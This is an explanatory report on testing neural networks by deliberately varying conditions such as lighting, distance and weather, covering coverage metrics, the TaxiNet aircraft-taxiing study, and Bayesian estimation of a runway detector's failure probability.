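# Testing neural networks by varying known contextual inputs

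## Black-box, white-box and what lies between

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers adjusted during training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Engineers use neural networks to recognise objects in camera images, steer vehicles and produce text, and in some of these uses a wrong output can injure someone. Testing a network means running it on chosen inputs and checking the outputs. Nobody can try every input, but a tester can pick conditions that probably matter, such as time of day, haze or the colour of a vehicle, vary them deliberately, and record how the outputs change. This doesn't require examining the network's internals, but it does require knowing more than the inputs and outputs alone show. The method therefore falls between two older approaches, black-box and white-box testing.

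### One classifier, two testers

Suppose a car has a classifier, a network that sorts its inputs into categories. It takes an image from the forward camera and labels it "pedestrian" or "clear". The image is a grid of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers in total. The network contains layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the products and passes on a result, called its activation. Training adjusts the weights until the network correctly labels a large set of example images.

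Black-box testing uses only a system's inputs and outputs. A black-box tester of this classifier can run ten thousand labelled photographs through it and count the mistakes, or search for failures by trial and error. With enough queries, the tester can also train a substitute network on the classifier's outputs and study that instead, a technique that *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* (2021) describes for attackers. The weak point of black-box testing is the choice of inputs. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, point out that there are so many possible inputs that evaluators have to use rules of thumb to decide which are relevant, and the results depend on those rules.

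White-box testing uses a system's internals, such as a network's weights, activations or gradients. A gradient lists how fast an output would change as each input value changes. The tester can use it to calculate which pixel changes would lower the network's "pedestrian" score fastest, whereas a black-box tester would have to guess. The tester can also see which neurons respond to a given image, or train the network a little further to see what dormant behaviour emerges. Grey-box testing falls between the two, because the tester knows something beyond inputs and outputs but does not make full use of the internals.

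### Why code coverage says little about a trained network

Programmers use standard coverage measures to find what their tests missed. Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that the tests ran, and branch coverage is the share of outcomes of its if-then choices that they reached. If a program treats speeds above 120 km/h differently and no test exceeds 120, branch coverage shows that an outcome was missed. *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (2020) notes that researchers have long disputed how well these measures correlate with finding faults. Industry still uses them widely because they are simple and take little effort to measure.

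Code coverage measures would be close to useless on the pedestrian classifier. The code that runs it is a loop that multiplies by weights, adds, applies a simple function and goes to the next layer, so a photograph of an empty road runs through the same lines as a photograph of a child at dusk. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) tested several systems with *DeepXplore*, an early tool for testing networks from the inside. For most of them, a single randomly picked input ran 100% of the code while activating fewer than 10% of the neurons. Devanbu, Dwyer and colleagues (2020) explain in *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* that the logic of ordinary software is in its flow of control and data, whereas a network's logic is in its weights and activation functions.

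Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage as a replacement, meaning the share of neurons whose activation rises above a threshold on at least one test input. Dozens of variants followed, and *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 89 papers on them. The evidence in the review is mostly discouraging. Li and colleagues found in 2019 that coverage based on neuron outputs had no significant correlation with misclassification rates on natural inputs, and Dong and colleagues found in 2020 that coverage correlated only weakly with robustness. A related measure, surprise coverage, compares the activations on test inputs with those on the training data, and it did correlate with error detection in a 2024 study by Yan and colleagues. For neuron coverage itself, *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports that corner cases still revealed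 misbehaviour after coverage had reached 100%.

*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) raises an objection that would still apply with better metrics. A network's neurons reflect features it learned from its training data, so a test set may score high simply because it shares the training set's biases. If the training images included no pedestrians at dusk, the network may have no neuron for them, and so no inactive neuron would reveal the gap.

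A tester can also measure thoroughness against something outside the network. *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* mentions requirements as one such standard, which stays the same however the developers built the system. For the classifier, the tester would measure what share of the intended driving conditions the tests reached.

### Varying the context, step by step

A context variable is a nameable condition of the input or situation, such as cloud cover, that a tester knows or expects to affect the network's behaviour. Context variation means changing one or more of these variables on purpose, holding the rest fixed where possible, and recording how the behaviour changes. The procedure has five steps.

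1. Choose the context variables and the values to try. Write one combination of values as c, for instance c = (dusk, 40 metres).
2. Produce an input for each combination. A simulator g can render an image from the conditions, x = g(c). Alternatively an editing operation Δ can alter an existing image x to match them, x′ = Δ(x, c).
3. Run the network f on the input and record the output, y = f(x) or y = f(x′).
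4. Apply the oracle, the rule that determines whether an output counts as correct.
5. Compare the results across the values of c.

Simulated and edited inputs have different weaknesses. Zhang and Li (2019) observe in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* that simulation is common in the car industry because it cuts the cost of testing. Open-source driving simulators are available. A simulator lets the tester control the whole scene, but its images may differ from a camera's in ways that affect the network. Editing starts from a real photograph but is limited to changes the editing tool can make convincingly. For example, darkening a photograph taken at noon does not add the light of street lamps that would be on at night.

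Step 4 can be the hardest. In its guidelines on testing AI-based systems, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2020) calls determining expected results the main challenge in the field. Varying the context often avoids this problem. In a simulator, the tester knows the right label because they placed the pedestrian there. An edited photograph keeps its original label, since a darkened picture of a pedestrian still shows a pedestrian. Testers call this second approach metamorphic testing. Where neither approach works, testers can compare the network's output with that of another system. Pei and colleagues ran several networks on the same input and treated disagreement as a sign that at least one was wrong, although this method misses errors that all the networks share.

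In an invented example, a tester builds 100 street scenes in a simulator, each with one pedestrian. The tester renders every scene four times, combining two times of day (noon and dusk) with two pedestrian distances (10 and 40 metres). Clothing, pose and street stay the same across the four versions. The oracle is simple, because the right label is always "pedestrian".

| Invented results: pedestrians missed | 10 metres | 40 metres |
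|---|---|---|
| Noon | 1 of 100 | 4 of 100 |
| Dusk | 3 of 100 | 31 of 100 |

The classifier missed the pedestrian in 39 of 400 tests, or about 10%, but this overall rate hides the combined effect of light and distance. Compared with noon at 10 metres, dusk alone adds two misses and distance alone adds three. If the two effects simply added up, there would be 6 misses at dusk and 40 metres, but there were 31. A tester who started from noon at 10 metres and changed only one condition at a time would not have tested this combination. The same scenes were used under every condition, and at 40 metres the classifier missed only 4 of them at noon, so at least 27 of the 31 failures at dusk came from the change of light, as this simulator renders it. The table does not measure false alarms because every scene contained a pedestrian.

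Whether a miss rate of 31 in 100 matters depends on where and when the car drives. The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions in which a system is meant to work, and the operational model is a probability distribution over how often each combination of conditions occurs in use. The failure probability is the chance of failure when conditions follow the operational model, calculated by multiplying each cell's miss rate by its probability and adding the products. If a commuter's car meets 90% of its pedestrians in noon-like light and 10% at dusk, split evenly between the two distances, its failure probability is 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.45 × 0.04 + 0.05 × 0.03 + 0.05 × 0.31, or about 4%. The same network in a delivery van that meets 20% at noon and 80% at dusk, with the same split between distances, has a failure probability of about 14%. If the manufacturer restricts the ODD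 to full daylight, the bottom row drops out and the same network's failure probability falls to 2.5%.

### Where the list of conditions comes from

Everything so far assumed that the tester already had lighting and distance in mind. The obvious place to find such context variables is the requirements. If a specification requires the classifier to work from dawn to dusk at up to 50 metres, it gives two variables and their ranges. Testers can also use physics to identify other variables and the likely direction of their effects. For example, a person at 40 metres fills about a sixteenth of the image area they fill at 10 metres, and a camera produces noisier pictures in dim light.

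Past failures can suggest specific variables to test. Pei and colleagues describe a Tesla on autopilot that crashed into a trailer the system had failed to recognise as an obstacle. The explanation they quote mentions the trailer's "white color against a brightly lit sky" and its high ride height, which gives a tester three variables: vehicle colour, sky brightness and ground clearance. Earlier test results can also suggest what to test next, on a smaller scale. For example, the results in the table above are a good reason to try 20 and 30 metres at dusk.

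Descriptions of the training data can also suggest which contexts to vary. Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box" access for information about how developers built and deployed a system, including documentation, data and internal evaluation findings, and they argue that it helps auditors design better-targeted tests. If the documentation shows that a contractor shot all the training images between nine and five, a tester would try dusk first. If someone with white-box access has found that the network relies heavily on the contrast between legs and road surface, the tester can vary trouser colour and paving with access only to the network's inputs and outputs.

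Relying on information from the developer has drawbacks. Le Merrer and Tredan (2026) argue in *Fade to grey* that each extra assumption makes an audit more efficient but also ties it to one kind of system and to the honesty of whoever supplied the information. They recommend assumptions that are "as dark as possible" and can be checked by outside means. A crash report or a law of optics seems less open to dishonesty than a manufacturer's data sheet about its own product. Even an honest source will omit conditions that nobody has thought of.

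### Changes of context and changes of pixels

Much of the published work on fooling image classifiers concerns a different kind of change. ISO defines an adversarial example as an input created by making small perturbations to a working example so that the model outputs an incorrect result with high confidence. The attacker looks for a pattern δ, with every entry smaller than a tiny bound ε, such that f(x + δ) is wrong although f(x) was right, and the two images look the same to a human. For the pedestrian classifier, δ has 150,528 entries, each of which the attacker can set separately.

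Context variation changes a few named variables, two in the example above, and the effect on the image is usually large and obvious. Such changes can occur naturally, as dusk does every day, whereas a harmful δ would hardly ever arise by chance. Describing a failure in terms of named variables also makes it easier to act on. An engineer who learns that the classifier fails at dusk beyond 30 metres can collect such images for training or tell the driver to take over.

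Success on one kind of test is little evidence of success on the other. A dusk image differs from its noon version by far more than ε at most pixels, so a network that withstands every tiny perturbation of the noon image may still fail at dusk. Similarly, a network that makes no errors across the tested lighting conditions and distances may still fail when an image is perturbed by a δ computed from the network's gradients. Pei and colleagues make a related complaint that adversarial images used for testing must be changed only invisibly, or else a person has to check whether the original label still applies.

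DeepXplore's best-known example is a change of context. A steering network built on Nvidia's DAVE-2 design correctly turned left on one road image but turned right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version of the same image. DeepXplore finds such cases by following gradients, and its users can constrain the search to realistic changes such as lighting or occlusion. How a tester searches is thus a separate choice from what the tester varies, and a white-box search can run over a context variable.

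### An unsettled vocabulary

The terms for these kinds of testing are used somewhat inconsistently. In software engineering, the colour of the box refers to the tester's knowledge of internal structure. In the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *black box testing* means the tester knows nothing of the internals, *focused testing* (another name for grey-box testing) allows some knowledge, and *White Box Testing* requires "explicit and substantial knowledge".

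Writers on neural networks divide black-box, grey-box and white-box methods differently. Guo and colleagues count a method as grey-box if it uses partial internal information but no weights or gradients. By that definition, 73.4% of the coverage criteria in their survey are grey-box. Neuron coverage would seem to be grey-box too, since it needs only activations, but Pei and colleagues introduced it as a white-box metric. Devanbu and colleagues discuss gradient-guided test generation under grey-box testing. In the literature on attacks, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* gives knowledge of part of the training data as its example of a grey-box attacker's advantage. That knowledge doesn't include any of the network's internals.

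In the strict software-engineering sense, context variation is black-box testing, because it relies on knowledge of input conditions such as dusk, not of the network's weights. ISO classes combinatorial testing, which runs specific combinations of values of several parameters, as a black-box technique, and the table of lighting and distance is an example. In imbus' glossary *The software testing technical terms*, "black-box" is a synonym for testing from a specification. Several researchers who vary known conditions also call their work black-box in this sense. Le Merrer and Tredan think the word is now used too loosely, noting that many academic audits called black-box assume prior knowledge, such as the distribution of the training data.

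The rest of this report uses "grey-box" in the wide sense, for tests that use some knowledge beyond inputs and outputs but do not make full use of the internals. That knowledge may be of the internals or of the conditions that affect behaviour. Tests that vary the context are normally grey-box in this sense, even when they are described as black-box. A test that varies the context but uses gradients to guide the search, as DeepXplore does, counts as white-box.

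## An aircraft taxiing system tested against time of day, cloud and position

The pedestrian classifier in the previous section labelled one image at a time. In a vehicle that steers by camera, each output moves the vehicle and so changes the next image. One bad estimate may do no harm, but a series of small errors can take the vehicle off course, so a tester has to vary the conditions of a whole run and check where the vehicle went. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) reports tests of this kind on TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centreline of a runway. TaxiNet was a simple prototype, and its scores don't show what networks can do in 2026. The study is still a useful demonstration because one team found failures, traced some of their causes and used what it learned to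 retrain the network.

### The system and its requirement

Boeing developed TaxiNet for Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. A neural network uses each picture from a forward-facing camera on the right wing to estimate the cross-track error (the aircraft's distance to the left or right of the centreline) and the heading error (the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline). A hand-written controller turns the two estimates into a steering angle. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) analyses a version of the network that has 24 layers and takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels.

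Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft always stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. This is easy to check because the simulator always has the aircraft's true position.

Boeing gave the network to the testers, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, without describing its training images, so they could not target known gaps in the training data. After drawing their first conclusions, they learned the training settings, trained their own copy of TaxiNet and repeated every experiment to check that differences between the two sites' computers had not affected the results. The conclusions did not change, and all the published numbers come from this second round.

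### Six conditions and a program to draw them

The team used VerifAI, a toolkit that Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019) introduced in *VERIFAI*. It picks a set of conditions, runs the system under them in a simulator, scores the run and stores the conditions and score in a table. One of its main uses is falsification, or searching for conditions under which a system violates its specification. In this test, the flight simulator X-Plane rendered the camera images and calculated how the aircraft moved.

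The team described the conditions in Scenic, a programming language in which each program defines a probability distribution over scenes. Each draw from the distribution gives a different scene. The program for TaxiNet had six dimensions.

| Condition | How the program drew it |
|---|---|
| Time of day | Evenly between 6 am and 6 pm |
| Rain | None with probability two-thirds, otherwise 25% to 100% |
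| Cloud | Six types from clear to stormy, with only compatible types in rain |
| Sideways position | Evenly, up to 8 m left or right of the centreline |
| Distance along the runway | Evenly, up to 2,000 m |
| Heading | Evenly, up to 30° off the centreline |

The team made some of these choices after experimenting. For example, X-Plane seemed to draw no rain below a setting of about 25%. They also tried varying the position and appearance of a tyre mark on the runway, but dropped this because the effect was negligible. They chose the ranges for position and heading so that the aircraft always started on the runway and could always reach the centreline within 10 seconds. Otherwise, some failures would have shown only that success was impossible from the starting position.

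Before this work, Scenic programs always drew from a fixed distribution. Fremont and colleagues added parameters that an outside search algorithm can set, so the results of earlier runs can influence which conditions are tested next. Their first experiment used random sampling and did not need these parameters, but some later experiments did.

### Scoring a run

Every run lasted 30 seconds. An aircraft that starts 8 m from the centreline breaks the 1.5 m rule immediately, so for these runs the team used a weaker specification. It requires the aircraft to come within 1.5 m of the centreline in the first 10 seconds and stay there until the end. The team wrote both specifications in Metric Temporal Logic, a notation for stating when a condition must hold.

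A run either meets such a specification or violates it, but VerifAI also calculates a number called the robustness, ρ, which measures by how much. It is positive when the run passes with room to spare and negative when the run fails. For the strict rule, the standard definition gives

ρ = 1.5 − (greatest distance from the centreline, in metres, during the run).

The weaker rule requires the aircraft to get within 1.5 m by second 10 and stay there until second 30, so it uses the same formula but counts only the distance from second 10 onwards. If the largest distance in that period is 1.1 m, ρ is 0.4, and if it is 2.3 m, ρ is −0.8.

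With this score, a tester can find conditions under which the aircraft barely passes. A search algorithm can also use the score to measure whether it is getting closer to a failure before it has found one.

### Where the aircraft failed

In over 4,000 random runs, TaxiNet met the weaker specification only 55.2% of the time, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1% of runs. The program did not sample conditions according to how often they occur at an airport, so the 44.8% failure rate is not a failure probability in the sense defined earlier.

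To find out which conditions mattered, the team plotted ρ against each variable. The program had drawn the time of day independently of the weather and the starting position, so runs at 8 am and 11 am had much the same mix of other conditions, and a consistent difference between them came from the hour. The hour made a large difference. TaxiNet regularly failed to follow the centreline in the early morning, but almost all late-morning runs succeeded.

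Cloud also affected the aircraft's performance, but the effect depended on the time of day. At 8 am the aircraft did much worse under dark stratus cloud than under a clear sky, and at 2 pm the reverse was true. Averaged over the day, these effects would partly cancel out, much as the overall miss rate in the pedestrian example hid the problem at dusk. The comparison is slightly less clean than the one for time of day because the program tied cloud type to rain, which may account for some of the difference.

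The starting distance made little difference along most of the runway, but between about 1,350 and 1,500 m the aircraft veered off completely, with ρ near −30, meaning it was more than 30 m from the centreline. The airport map showed that another runway crosses this one at about 1,450 m, and neither the centreline nor the edge markings were clear in the images from there.

Fremont and colleagues attributed the early-morning failures to dim light and the failures near 1,450 m to the obscured markings. Both explanations are plausible, and the map and images support the second, but the team did not report testing either by changing only the suspected cause, as it had done for the afternoon failures.

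### Diagnosis by switching a factor off

TaxiNet did poorly between 2 and 3 pm under a clear sky, even though the runway is bright and easy to see then. Too much light could not be the reason, because TaxiNet did very well at noon, when the light is brightest. The team compared images from different hours and noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. The shadow is much fainter under cloud, which would explain why stratus helped at 2 pm.

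This was still only a suspicion, so they tested it with a new Scenic program that kept the sky clear and the starting position fixed and varied only the time of day. They picked the times with a Halton sampler, which spaces its points more evenly than random draws and so requires fewer runs. They ran the experiment twice, once normally and once with shadows turned off in X-Plane. The score fluctuated strongly through the afternoon in the normal runs, but the fluctuations disappeared when shadows were off.

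The earlier plots showed that the time of day affected performance, but not why, because the hour changes several things together, including the brightness and colour of the light, the angle of the sun and the shadow. Turning shadows off isolates their effect. Two runs at 2:30 pm, one with shadows and one without, share the same sun, sky, starting position and network, so if only the run with shadows goes wrong, the shadows made the difference. This controlled experiment is easy to run in a simulator but impossible on a real runway, where nobody can remove an aircraft's shadow without also blocking the sunshine.

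The experiment implicates shadows in general, not specifically the aircraft's own, because turning off shadow rendering removes every shadow in the scene. However, the aircraft's shadow was the one the team had seen crossing the picture. The experiment also covers only one starting position under one kind of sky.

More importantly, it doesn't explain what happened inside the network. The network may have treated the edge of the shadow as a painted line, or lost the real centreline where the shadow fell across it. Or the shadow may have disturbed its estimates in some less intuitive way, perhaps because few training images included a shadow like it. Any of these could produce the same pair of curves. A tester could narrow down the explanations by varying the context further, for instance by drawing a shadow that never touches the centreline, or could examine the network's activations, which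 would be white-box testing.

The result is also specific to one trained network rather than to the task. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, tested a different version of TaxiNet in X-Plane in the morning, in the evening and at night, under clear and overcast skies. They sampled the network's outputs at about a million combinations of position and conditions to estimate the starting positions from which the aircraft would eventually leave the runway. The aircraft's visible shadow in the evening hardly affected the estimate. Cloud also made little difference, which they attribute to a step that averages the image before the network receives it.

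From one starting position in the morning, the network in this version mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline and steered the aircraft off the runway. At night the marking was too dark to see, and the aircraft taxied successfully from the same position. From other positions, darkness hid the centreline and caused failures. Shadows were not the main problem for this network, although a tester who knew only the 2020 study would have expected them to be.

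### Network or controller?

A failed run does not show whether the fault lies in the network or the controller, TaxiNet's main components. To find out, Fremont and colleagues reran the failing cases, replacing the network's estimates with the true cross-track and heading errors from the simulator. The aircraft then met the weaker specification every time. Since the controller worked when it had correct information, the team attributed all the failures to the network's wrong estimates.

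Correct estimates were enough to prevent the failures in the 2020 study, but a different controller might also have coped better with the wrong ones. Chakraborty and colleagues found that the size of an estimation error did not reliably predict whether the aircraft would leave the runway. The controller could correct for large errors from some starting positions, while small errors from others built up until the aircraft ran off.

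Chakraborty and Bansal had made a similar substitution in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022), comparing the real system with an ideal one whose network is always right. The real system's extra failures were mostly near the left and right edges of the runway. Unsafe starting positions were symmetrical about the centreline for the ideal system but not for the real one. The 2024 paper traces the asymmetry to the camera on the right wing, which has a better view of the centreline when the aircraft is to the left of it.

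### Retraining on discovered failures

Fremont and colleagues then tried to repair the network with new training images. The simplest approach was to draw a training set of the same size as the original from the Scenic program they had used for testing. They trained one network on randomly drawn scenes and another on scenes from the Halton sampler. For a third, they changed the program to concentrate on weak spots. It placed half of the scenes between 1,200 and 1,600 m, around the intersection, up from a fifth in the original program, and 35% in the first 400 m, where the retrained networks also had trouble.

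| Network | Met the weaker specification | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on random scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on Halton scenes | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with emphasis on weak spots | 86% | 0.5% |

General retraining removed the dependence on time of day and cloud, but not the failures at the intersection. The third network did better at the intersection, where the aircraft rarely left the runway but still typically strayed several metres from the centreline. This network did worse than the other two retrained networks along the rest of the runway.

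If each percentage in the table is based on about 4,000 runs, as the 82% is, chance alone could explain the gap between 82% and 83%, but not the drop from 3.9% to 0.6% in runs that left the runway. Some of the jump from 55% to 82% may come from training and testing under matching conditions, because the new training images came from the same program as the test runs. These results do not show that the retrained networks would do as well on another runway.

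The team wrote the program for the third network by hand, but VerifAI also has a cross-entropy sampler that repeatedly shifts the distribution towards conditions that have produced bad scores. The sampler started from the general program and tested the network retrained on random scenes. After around 1,200 runs, it settled on a distribution that put about 95% of starting positions between 1,200 and 1,600 m and most of the rest in the first 200 m. That network performed worst in these two stretches.

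Adding failures to an existing training set worked less well. The team took the network that had scored 82%, enlarged its training data by 20% and trained it for 20 more passes. Its overall score rose to 85% when the added data were more general scenes, stayed at 82% with scenes from the learned failure distribution, and fell to 73% with only images of the intersection, a known failure.

The reason for the drop is not obvious. Networks often get worse at old tasks when they are trained on new data, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting, but here the old images still made up five-sixths of the data. Intersection scenes also do not seem harmful in themselves, since half the training scenes for the network that scored 86% came from the stretch around the intersection. The team found the drop only because they retested the network under the full range of conditions and not just at the intersection.

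Chakraborty and colleagues got similar results with their version. They added failure images to the original training data, carefully balancing safe and unsafe examples, which shrank the set of unsafe starting conditions by 20%. On a second runway, however, the retrained network did worse than the old one from some positions, and it failed where another runway merged from the right, a situation the added images did not cover. They also left TaxiNet unchanged and trained a separate network to recognise dangerous images during taxiing. Slowing the aircraft whenever this detector flagged an image shrank the unsafe set by 42%.

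Fremont and colleagues wrote that a 14% failure rate is "clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system", though they added that Boeing never meant to deploy the prototype. They suggested repeating the cycle of testing and retraining, using more training images, choosing a more complex network and adding white-box methods to make the search more efficient. All of their evidence comes from simulation, which can mislead. When Fremont, Kim and colleagues repeated simulated tests of a self-driving car on a real track (*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, 2020), only 62.5% of the cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track.

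### TaxiNet since 2020

Falsification can show that a system fails, but a search that finds no failure does not show that the system is safe. Păsăreanu and colleagues, who worked with Boeing, make this point about VerifAI. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), two of whom co-wrote the 2020 study, also make it in *ScenicProver*. Their tool extends Scenic to combine simulated tests, mathematical proofs and manufacturers' guarantees into one bound on the probability that a system meets its specification. *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications* (Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues, 2026) extends VerifAI in a similar way, by using separate tests on straights, bends, intersections and roundabouts to estimate how a car will do on a long route.

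Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced the camera and the TaxiNet network with a table of error rates. They ran 11,108 labelled images through the network and counted how often each true position and heading led to each estimate. When the aircraft was pointing straight ahead, for example, the network estimated this correctly in 67.5% of cases. They then combined the table with simple models of the controller and the aircraft to calculate the probability that the aircraft would leave the taxiway. The calculation assumes that the images are representative and that conditions do not change during operation.

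The 2020 plots against time of day suggest that this second assumption is a serious one. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) divided Boeing's images into bright and dark ones and found that the network classified the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. For an aircraft that very probably starts on the centreline and pointing straight ahead, the worst-case probability of straying too far was 0.030 in bright conditions and 0.551 in dark ones. Pooling the images, which treats all lighting as one condition, gave 0.307, far too high for bright conditions and far too low for dark ones.

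Other researchers have tried to prove that the aircraft stays on the runway. A proof needs a mathematical description of the images the camera can produce, and none exists. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Katz and colleagues therefore trained a second network to generate the image for any position and heading, and joined it to the controller's network so that standard tools could analyse the two together. This required shrinking colour images of 200 by 360 pixels to grey ones of 8 by 16, as Cai, Fan and Bak explain in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024).

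The simplified system has become a standard test problem. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark built on the combined network. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) use a similar taxiing task as one of four test cases for "shields", which block unsafe actions while a system runs.

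These proofs are hard to relate to the conditions that Fremont and colleagues varied, because the image generator of Katz and colleagues varies its images using random numbers with no direct physical meaning. An engineer therefore cannot tell which hours or weather a proof over a range of those numbers covers. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) replaces the random numbers with named physical quantities. Its smallest taxiing generator reproduced unseen images more accurately than the original generator, which has about 55 times as many parameters, but its new proofs are for a car-braking problem, not taxiing. The guarantees apply to the generated images, and no one has yet proved that a real camera's images stay within the same bounds.

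## Estimating how often a runway detector fails

A tester needs an operational model to turn test results into a failure probability, and the TaxiNet study did not have one. If failures are rare, the tester also needs either a very large number of tests or a good way to choose a small number. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) present a way to choose them in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*. They tried it on a prototype neural network that finds runways in camera images, made by Xwing, a company working on an autonomous cargo aircraft. Xwing funded the study, and two of the four authors worked there. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) then built the method into an argument for certifying such networks in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*.

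### Two variables instead of pixels

The detector takes a colour image from a forward-facing camera and outputs the four corners of the runway and a box around it. Other software uses the corners to work out where the aircraft is during a landing. Moss and colleagues count a test as failed if the network misses the runway, but not if it raises a false alarm.

They rendered the test images in X-Plane, the simulator from the TaxiNet study. They varied the glide slope angle, which is how steeply the aircraft descends towards the runway, from 1 to 7 degrees, and the distance to the runway from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles (a nautical mile is 1.85 km). Each image corresponds to a point x = (angle, distance), so the search has only two dimensions. A search over pixels would have had hundreds of thousands of dimensions or more, and most of the images would not have looked like a runway.

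The operational model p(x) gives each point on the map a weight. The angle follows a bell curve centred on 3 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. The distance follows half a bell curve that peaks at the runway, with a spread of 1 nautical mile and a cut-off at 4. Moss and colleagues explain the distance curve by saying that a detection is more likely to be required as the aircraft gets closer, so it reflects a judgement about need rather than a record of where aircraft spend their time. At constant speed, an aircraft takes as long to fly from 4 to 2 miles as from 2 to 0, but the curve gives the farther half only 4.5% of the weight.

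### The surrogate

Rendering images and running the network on them is slow, so the method fits a surrogate model, a Gaussian process, to the tests already run and uses it to predict the result at each untested point x. Nearby tests count most in each prediction, and the model also gives the prediction a standard deviation σ̂(x), which is larger where there are few tests nearby.

A formula called the kernel sets how quickly one test's influence fades with distance. Moss and colleagues use

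k(x, x′) = s² exp(−|x − x′| / ℓ),

with s and ℓ both about 0.9. Taken as it stands, the formula gives two points 0.9 units apart a correlation of 0.37, and two points 3 units apart a correlation of 0.04. They chose this kernel because it allows results to vary a good deal between neighbouring points.

A Gaussian process can output any real number, but each test has only two results, pass (0) or fail (1). The method turns each pass into a negative score and each fail into a positive one, fits the process to the scores, and maps its predictions back into the range from 0 to 1. The output, f̂(x), is the predicted probability that the detector fails at x.

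Suppose the detector passes a test at 2 miles and fails one at 3 miles, both at the same angle. Then f̂ is 0.5 at 2.5 miles, lower at shorter distances and higher at longer ones. The predicted failure boundary is the line where f̂ = 0.5. Before any tests, f̂ is 0.5 everywhere because there is no evidence either way.

### Three rules for the next test

In each round of the method, three rules each pick one new test, the detector runs on the three images, and the surrogate is refitted with the new results.

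1. **Explore uncertainty.** Test the point with the highest σ̂(x) · p(x)^(1/t), where t is the number of the round (leaving out a constant). This is where the surrogate knows least, with a preference for common conditions. The preference fades. A condition with a hundredth of the peak weight has its score multiplied by 0.01 in round 1, relative to the peak, but by 0.63 in round 10 and by more than 0.95 in round 100.
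2. **Refine the failure boundary.** The product f̂(1 − f̂) is largest, at 0.25, where f̂ is 0.5. The rule adds a tenth of σ̂ to this product, multiplies by the same fading preference, and takes the highest point.
3. **Sample likely failures.** Mark every point where f̂ plus a tenth of σ̂ is at least 0.5, and draw one of the marked points at random in proportion to p(x).

The rules favor different tests, and Moss and colleagues measured what each contributes on an invented problem with two separate square failure regions. They allowed 90 tests and averaged the results over five repetitions. With the boundary rule alone, the estimated failure probability was off by 94%, apparently because the search settled on one region and missed the other. Failure sampling alone was off by 22%, exploration alone by 4.4%, and all three together by 3.6%. Exploration therefore accounted for nearly all of the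 estimate's accuracy on this problem. The other two rules helped mainly by finding failures, which matters a great deal to an engineer who wants to repair the network. With all three rules, 30% of the tests failed, compared with only 4% with exploration alone.

### Weighting the failures

Write f(x) = 1 if the detector fails at x and 0 if it does not. The failure probability is the total operational weight of the failing points,

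P = ∫ p(x) f(x) dx.

The obvious way to estimate it is to draw n points from p and count the share that fail. When failures are rare, nearly all of those tests pass and say little. Importance sampling draws the points from some other distribution q, which the tester can concentrate where failures are likely, and corrects for this by weighting each result:

P ≈ (1/n) Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] f(xᵢ).

If q makes a condition ten times as common in the tests as it is in operation, each failure there counts for a tenth.

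In an invented example, the angle is 2, 3 or 4 degrees in 10%, 80% and 10% of cases, and the distance is 1, 2 or 3 miles in 60%, 30% and 10%. Each cell in the resulting grid of nine has a probability equal to the product of its angle and distance probabilities, and the detector fails in three of the cells.

| Angle | 1 mile | 2 miles | 3 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2° | 0.06 | 0.03 (fails) | 0.01 (fails) |
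| 3° | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 4° | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 (fails) |

The true failure probability is 0.03 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.05. Suppose a search has roughly located the failures and puts 30 of its 100 tests in each of the three failing cells and the other 10 elsewhere. Ninety tests fail. Each of the 30 failures at 2 degrees and 2 miles has a weight of 0.03/0.3 = 0.1, and each of the other 60 has a weight of 0.01/0.3, or about 0.033. The weights add up to 3 + 2 = 5, and dividing by 100 tests gives the true failure probability of 0.05, even though 90% of the tests failed.

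As with the pedestrian classifier, different weights would give a different estimate. If 2 and 4 degrees each occurred in only 2% of cases, the same three failing cells would give a failure probability of 1%.

For a detector that always gives the same output for the same image, Moss and colleagues take one more shortcut. They lay a grid of 500 by 500 points over the map, ask the surrogate for a yes-or-no prediction ĝ at each one (yes if f̂ is at least 0.5), and calculate

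P̂ = Σ p(xᵢ) ĝ(xᵢ) / Σ p(xᵢ).

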